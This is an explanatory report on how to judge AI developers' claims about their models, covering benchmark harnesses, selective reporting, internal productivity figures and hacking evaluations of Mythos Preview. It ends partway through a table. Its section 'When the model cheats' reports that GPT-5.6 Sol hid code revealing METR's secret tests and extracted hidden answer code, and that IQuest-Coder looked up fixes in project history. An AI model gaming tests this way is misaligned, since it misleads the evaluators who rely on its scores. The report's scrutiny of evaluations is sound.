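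In the best-known cases of a larger gap, the developer and the outsider ran the test differently. In December 2024, OpenAI said its new o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch tested o3 within days of its release in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that the model did worse than OpenAI had originally stated.

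In the December livestream, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used an unusually large amount of computing to answer, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out that the announcement contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch's result agreed with the lower score, but news coverage reported the higher one. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get the higher performance from the model.

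Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the difference may have arisen because OpenAI used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The model had also changed. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, that the released o3 was not the preview the foundation had tested in December. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76% on its low computing setting and 88% on its high one. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% on low, although "low" may not mean the same amount of computing in both tests.

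Whether the 25% score misled people depends on what they wanted to know. Those asking how soon AI would do research-level mathematics were right to take it seriously, since OpenAI's September 2026 table lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. But the 10% score was the one people needed when deciding whether to pay for o3 in April 2025.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are further apart, though one organization measured both and published them on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six effort settings, with the cost of each run.

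| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, standard harness ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter harness ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The harness made far more difference than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best run on the standard harness, and it cost less.

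OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, argues that the benchmark's official harness lowered the model's score by discarding its memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages too. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move and gradually lost its record of what it had tried. OpenAI switched on two features that its own products use. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

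OpenAI's argument is reasonable, because any developer who builds on its models can use the same two features, and a customer who does will get a result closer to 99.9% than to 62.7%. ARC Prize accepts that this is worth measuring and now publishes both results. But it designed the standard harness to test every company's model under the same conditions, which are necessary for comparing companies.

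OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% on OpenAI's own harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness and said the harness changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The table has no score for Sol with the same features, even though OpenAI had reported five weeks earlier that those features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison spread and admits that The Next Web repeated it without the caveat. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

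The table also gives 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. A reader who trusted the table would have been right that Astra was much better than Sol at these games, but could have badly overestimated Astra's lead over Opus 5.

### When the model cheats

Sometimes an outside tester can't settle on a single number. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI agents, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions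 that revealed the secret tests METR would grade it on. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the longest tasks.

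Counting every cheat as a failure probably makes the model look weaker than it is, because it might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting every cheat as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, partly from the long-term trend and partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so the outside check depended in part on the developer's own results.

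A developer that ran the same tasks and didn't look for cheating could have published the 270-hour figure in good faith. Something like this happened with IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs for models to fix. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that an outside developer found that the test environment contained each software project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report, and that the model had looked up the fixes. An outsider who reran the test in the same environment would have confirmed the score, so catching the error required somebody to read what the model had done.

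### When the outsider gets it wrong

Outside testers make mistakes too, and many of these make a model look worse than it is. In a post on how benchmarking goes wrong, Epoch AI described testing several open models, which any company may host, through different hosting companies. Some hosts returned empty answers, cut answers short or rejected requests that came too fast. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch deliberately counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment. It doesn't do this for the scores it normally publishes, but a less careful tester might. Newer models fared worse because hosts hadn't yet fixed the bugs, so outside scores are least reliable in the days after a launch, when people most want them.

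When a model acts as an agent, the choice of harness alone can change its score substantially. Epoch found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that OpenAI introduced, and changed the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15 points. This is relevant to an older dispute over o1, the model before o3. Reiter recounts in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that the researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had gamed the test, though he conceded that its changes might be defensible. Two honest testers using different harnesses could also get scores about 10 points apart.

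Some gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores come from tasks that one side didn't run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

A low outside score is evidence against a developer's claim only if the outsider ran the model properly. One sign of a proper run is that the outsider can reproduce known scores for other models with the same setup. Epoch's GPQA results meet this standard, since they are close to seven companies' published scores and to the score that Mistral endorsed.

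### Choosing which tests to show

Rerunning the tests a developer reported doesn't show how its model would do on the tests it left out. To study which tests developers choose to report, Baack and his co-authors collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in the announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most frequently mentioned benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer comparing two companies' models from their announcements would often have found few tests in common.

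This shows that developers have plenty of freedom to choose which tests to report, but it doesn't prove that they were picking tests that made their models look good. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them, and a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code. The study also left out system cards, where developers report many more results.

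Developers also have some freedom in how they describe the tests. LiveCodeBench is meant to measure coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once used it as evidence of "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers also write some of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own model, more than half of them published in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Its launch table for GPT-6 Astra labels eight of the 40 rows "internal", and outsiders can't easily rerun those tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test, on which Astra's error rate was 4.2%.

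The same table includes results that a purely self-serving company would have left out. Astra trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and by 4.5 points on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that firm's coding index, Astra scores 67.0, slightly behind Claude Opus 5 at 68.1. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's coding index score blank, and The Next Web reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. The omission might be innocent, since Fable 5.1 was two days old when OpenAI published the table and may not have had a score yet.

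OpenAI then changed the table. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post from the afternoon of 3 September and found that five sets of scores had changed within about three hours. Three of the changes favored Astra. Its hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, and it gained 0.2 points on a coding test. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Fable 5.1's score dropped from 87.8% to 78%, and Sol's also fell. The other two changes were unfavorable to Astra. Sol's score on a hacking test doubled, which narrowed Astra's lead, and two Anthropic models improved on a medical benchmark.

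The Next Web thought the changes went mostly one way, but a three-to-two split is weak evidence of that. OpenAI has since restored the original hallucination rate and Fable's 87.8%. It told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and that it was trying to give its best estimate. That explanation is plausible for FrontierMath. The published scores fit a test of about 40 problems, so each problem is worth around 2.5 points and Fable's sudden drop amounts to four problems. But if a score can shift by four problems in an afternoon, a four-problem lead is also weak evidence that one model is better than another.

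OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score before the launch. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which ARC Prize measured at the maximum effort setting. The published score was 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured at the "high" setting. OpenAI disclosed below the table that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of the six settings added 1.6 points to their average of 98.3%. Picking the best of several runs could add more on a test where the model isn't already near 100%.

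### Testing many versions of a model

A developer can also choose which version of a model to report results for. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers. According to Reiter, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, found that large developers submitted many private variants of a model and published only the result of the best one, which might not be the version customers could use.

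Asking people which of several variants they prefer is a sensible way for a company to choose which one to sell. But the published score is misleading if it comes from the same votes that picked the winner, because the winning variant will usually have been lucky as well as good. The score is also misleading if the company then sells a different variant. Collecting new votes on the version being sold would correct both errors.

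Singh and colleagues raised two other complaints that fresh votes would not fix. Large developers received much more of the arena's data, which they could use to train models to please its voters. The arena also dropped open models from the rankings more often than models from OpenAI and Google. Reiter, who dislikes leaderboards in general, relays only the critics' case. Neither complaint shows that the top-ranked models are bad. A model trained on what arena voters like may really be more pleasant to talk to, but its ranking is weaker evidence that it is better at anything else.

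### Old questions and wrong answers

Rerunning a benchmark can't expose contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The best remedy is to write new tasks. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that the models might have seen the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the second version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

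Contamination could explain some of that drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell which. Astra still scored well above Sol on the new tasks, so the claim that it is the better hacker holds up. OpenAI also wrote in the opening paragraphs of the launch post that Astra "saturates" ExploitBench, but readers can infer much less from that about real software than a perfect score suggests.

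Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% had official answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so even if every other question is sound, roughly 5% of the answer key may be wrong. A model loses marks when it correctly answers a question whose official answer is wrong. An extremely high score should make a reader suspect that the model has seen the answer key, since that is the easiest way to match its errors. Developers kept citing the exam after the review, and more than 60% of the mentions that Baack and his colleagues recorded date from that period.

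### Questions to ask of a score

These cases suggest a few questions for anyone reading a launch table:

1. Is the tested version on sale, with the same amount of computing? If not, the score is a forecast of what customers may get later.
2. Did every model in the comparison use the same harness, tools and scoring? The answer is usually in a footnote, if it is anywhere. A score on Humanity's Last Exam with web search, for example, can't be set against one without it.
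3. How many tasks are there? On a test of 40 problems, a lead of 5 points is two problems.
4. Could an outsider run the test, and has one done so? An internal benchmark deserves much less trust than GPQA Diamond.
5. Are the tasks newer than the model's training data, and did anyone check how the model got its answers?

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. According to a footnote, the benchmark's creators produced the Claude score under the official settings. OpenAI used that score instead of the results in Anthropic's system card, for which Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI ran Astra itself and reported its best result across all effort settings. Both scores are for a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and both include partial credit.

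The table doesn't give the number of tasks, so a reader can't tell whether 2.4 points is more than noise. A reader can reasonably believe that Astra is about as good as Opus 5 at this kind of work, but the two scores are too close to justify OpenAI's heading for that part of the post, "The world's best computer use model".

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he wasn't surprised by last-minute changes, because the checkpoint, harness and grading are often still changing in the days before a launch. He wants companies that revise a published score to state what changed in the test, which would make the revision easier for readers to understand.

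## How can outsiders judge results that only the company can measure?

Some claims rest on the company's own code, messages and staff, so outsiders cannot rerun the measurements. Outsiders can still find out what the company counted and who did the rating, then work out what else would have to be true for the headline claim to follow.

### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic introduced its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that its tracking system can attribute to Claude, according to a footnote. The remaining 20% includes lines by Claude that the system missed and code that other software generated automatically, so people probably write less than that.

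Other counts of AI-written code at Anthropic give different figures. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted an earlier version of that claim, which followed a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported in January that a spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%, and that the engineer Boris Cherny gave 100% for his own code. The article also cited a study in *Science* that put the AI-written share of US Python functions on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, at about 29%. Anthropic's figure is much higher, but the study doesn't contradict it, because Anthropic's engineers aren't typical programmers.

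A share of 80% sounds as though Claude has taken over four-fifths of the engineers' work. But Anthropic also says that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that came from elsewhere, it would amount to 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. The two figures are therefore consistent with engineers writing as much code as ever while Claude adds far more on top. (They probably write less. One employee told colleagues that it had been about five months since they last wrote any.)

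Some of the added code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes may be valuable, but the estimate doesn't measure time saved, because nobody would have spent four years making them.

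### From code to research

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how large the true gain could be and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025 and the code is no more verbose. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

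An extreme case shows why the eightfold rise is informative. Suppose engineers used to split their time evenly between coding and other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding suddenly took no time, they could finish twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either extra code is useful even when the other work doesn't keep pace, or the average line is now worth less. If a line is worth a quarter of what it was, eight times as many lines amount to only twice as much useful code.

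Only someone who can read the code could tell which explanation is right. Anthropic reports that its staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, though many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. Even good code may not lead to more discoveries. One commenter on Kwa's post argued that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

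In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using its best internal model put the figure at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls on Slack.

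Such answers depend heavily on wording. In a separate survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence for the company's conclusion, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

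An honest answer of 12 could also be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. Anthropic itself cites this principle, Amdahl's law, and has so much new code that human review has become a bottleneck.

### When Claude rates Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of several that would let the public follow AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and graded the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to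 AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose, described and checked. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work measured, but someone who saw only the headline might think Claude was setting the direction. A quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress. The index can cover only work that leaves a written record, so it may miss decisions that researchers make in conversation.

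Anthropic used its own models to do the grading. If the grader wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level work to AL4, the reported share of 26% would correspond to a true share of about 18%. If it promoted 20%, the true share would be 7.5%. But such errors can explain only a limited part of the rise if the same model graded both months in the same way, because the total in February was below 1%, too low for the grader to have been wrongly promoting 10% of lower-level work. The error rate could still have grown, since Claude may now do more work that falls near the line between AL3 and AL4.

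Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. These evaluators could estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points by having people grade a random sample of 400 pieces of work without seeing Claude's grades.

Anthropic tested the fairness of a Claude judge in another study. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A judge biased toward Claude would have preferred its suggestions in both tests. The 64% also covers only moments when the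 researcher had gone off course, and in an even mix of good and bad human moves Claude would win only about 42% of the time.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that, by the company's own measurements, OpenAI now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had set the September deadline in October 2025, so OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged the result. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so an outsider can't tell whether the system passed easily or barely.

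OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often its agents succeeded at researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Many employers would be happy with a human intern who needed that much help, but an agent that needs it is far from one that can work alone for several days.

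The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If an agent clearly succeeded at 45 tasks out of 100, clearly failed at 15 and had uncertain outcomes on 40, the reported rate would be 75%, while the true rate could be from 45% to 85%. Readers could work out that range only if OpenAI published the number of uncertain cases.

OpenAI also reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running around the clock for each person would give a ratio of 3. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on a failed approach counts the same as time spent solving the problem.

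The spending figures are somewhat better evidence of usefulness. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI could have sold that computing power or used it to train models, so it presumably thinks the agents are worth having. But the spending doesn't show how much the agents speed up research. OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power was also growing while the number of experiments per person rose, and that high-level planning still made up a minimal part of what agents produced.

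### METR's view from inside Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speedup its researchers got from AI as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

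Anyone who assumed that Anthropic always exaggerates its progress would have adjusted the public figure downward, which was the wrong direction. Fast progress impresses investors, but it may be less welcome in a report about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

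METR could say this because it had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

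The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. The estimate depends on which models and methods go into it.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
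| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

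METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. That is a large effect, but far smaller than readers might infer from the staff's answer of 12.

METR checked Anthropic's interpretation more than its data. It relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, so any bias in those scores would also bias the estimate. Readers can't repeat the analysis either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown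 Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Both reasons may be sincere, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration. This is one point in favor of their judgment, because people are less likely to have read their own expectations into ambiguous data when the result surprises them.

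### Discoveries and proofs

Outsiders may be able to examine a claimed discovery even if they can't see how the company made it. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a team of Claude agents had worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 of computing. But people had done the harder job of choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

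It is harder to check who deserves the credit. Anthropic claims that Claude helped discover an enzyme system, and a research group in Copenhagen has given its own account of the work. Other laboratories can test whether an enzyme does what its discoverers say, but they can't test how much Claude contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need dated records of what the scientists already knew, what they told Claude and what it answered. If the prompts already contained the main finding, Claude may only have explained it well.

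Mathematics allows a much stronger check. OpenAI has published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, some with formal proofs. In a formal proof, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a computer language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, and anyone with the files can repeat it. A false theorem can pass only if the checker has a bug or the author added a false assumption, and Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

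Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the author mistakenly writes that every such number is the sum of two whole numbers, *at least one* of which is prime. That is trivial to prove, because each one is 2 plus another whole number (10 is 2 + 8, for example). The computer would rightly accept the short proof, but the announcement that Goldbach's conjecture had been proved would be false.

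Anyone could spot that slip, but a theorem in research mathematics may depend on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A specialist therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but can let the computer check the proof, which may be far longer.

Manuscripts without formal proofs need human referees, who can't quickly read hundreds of papers but could start with a random sample. If they checked 30 papers and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the rest were wrong. In a batch of 300, that could still leave nearly 30 bad papers, so a mathematician who wanted to build on one theorem would have to check that one.

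Selective reporting is less of a problem for proofs than for benchmark scores, because a correct proof stays correct no matter how many other attempts failed. But 722 manuscripts could come from 1,000 attempts or 100,000, and a potential customer would want to know how many.

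## When a developer says its model is dangerous, is the claim evidence or marketing?

A company that warns about its own model is also advertising how capable the model is. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it wouldn't release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Only selected organizations could use it, to find weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. Outsiders have since tested the model in several ways, so readers can compare much of what Anthropic said with their results.

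### What Anthropic claimed

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), makes two claims about Mythos Preview's abilities, which people often confused in the later debate. The first is that the model is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, the mistakes in software that can let an attacker in. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second claim is that the model can turn a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. This is a separate skill, because someone who knows about a flaw may still be unable to use it in an attack.

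Anthropic also predicted that other models would soon gain these abilities, with possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

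### The sceptics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that Anthropic had left out the facts needed to judge its claim. Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that she listed three omissions: the rate of false positives (warnings about flaws that aren't real), a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review. Without the false positive rate, readers can't tell whether a tool that finds 5,000 real flaws does so in 5,500 warnings, which would be remarkable, or in 500,000, which would make it nearly useless.

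Khlaaf said the vague language raised the question of whether Anthropic was seeking more investment. She also thought withholding the model helped Anthropic's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking the company's claims.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that Mythos Preview's abilities weren't new. He pointed out that Anthropic had already credited its previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given. Anthropic's main comparison was a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain Newport considered solid but incremental. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

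That benchmark, CyberGym, couldn't have settled the matter. The model gets a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find new flaws or build a complete attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a later score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which would cut Mythos Preview's lead to about 9 points. Epoch AI also suspects that faulty tasks keep any model from scoring much higher than Mythos Preview did.

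Other critics pointed to Anthropic's coming stock market listing. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* called the project Anthropic's "IPO story" and noted that the company announced the project's expansion at about the time it disclosed a draft prospectus and a large funding round.

OpenAI's Sam Altman was ruder. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he said on a podcast that the announcement was like telling people a bomb was about to fall on them and offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

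### What withholding the model cost

The usual reply is that withholding a product costs revenue, so a company wouldn't do it just for attention. If Anthropic gave up enough revenue, its warning was a costly signal, meaning one that a company with an ordinary model couldn't afford to copy.

But it is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. It said from the start that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, so it was only postponing sales, and it planned to charge participants once their credits ran out. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve many more customers. According to *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, a second-hand summary, the *Financial Times* reported that a shortage of computing power was delaying a wider release.

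A company close to going public can also make up for lost sales through a higher valuation. Suppose that a general release in April would have brought Anthropic an extra $500 million of profit. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, so the warning would have offset that loss if it raised the valuation by about 0.05%. A company with a less dangerous model could make the same calculation, so withholding the model was only weak evidence that the warning was true.

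Anthropic took a bigger risk by giving the model to outsiders who could find it ordinary. They included Google, which competes with Anthropic, and the UK's AISI, which published its results about a week after the announcement. Even a company that believes its warning can choose the most public way to deliver it, and Anthropic could have arranged all this access quietly. Div Garg, a Stanford researcher, told Mashable that one could argue there was no need for a public announcement, but he also thought that limiting access was what a responsible business should do.

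### How good was it at attacking?

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

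The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial ones.

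OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good. Because GPT-5.5 was on general sale and no catastrophe followed, some people took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated. But some of the comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic had given its partners. In May, AISI reported results for what it called a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint" (quoted in ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

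| Model | Company network | Industrial control system |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, AISI's first test | 3 of 10 | not completed |
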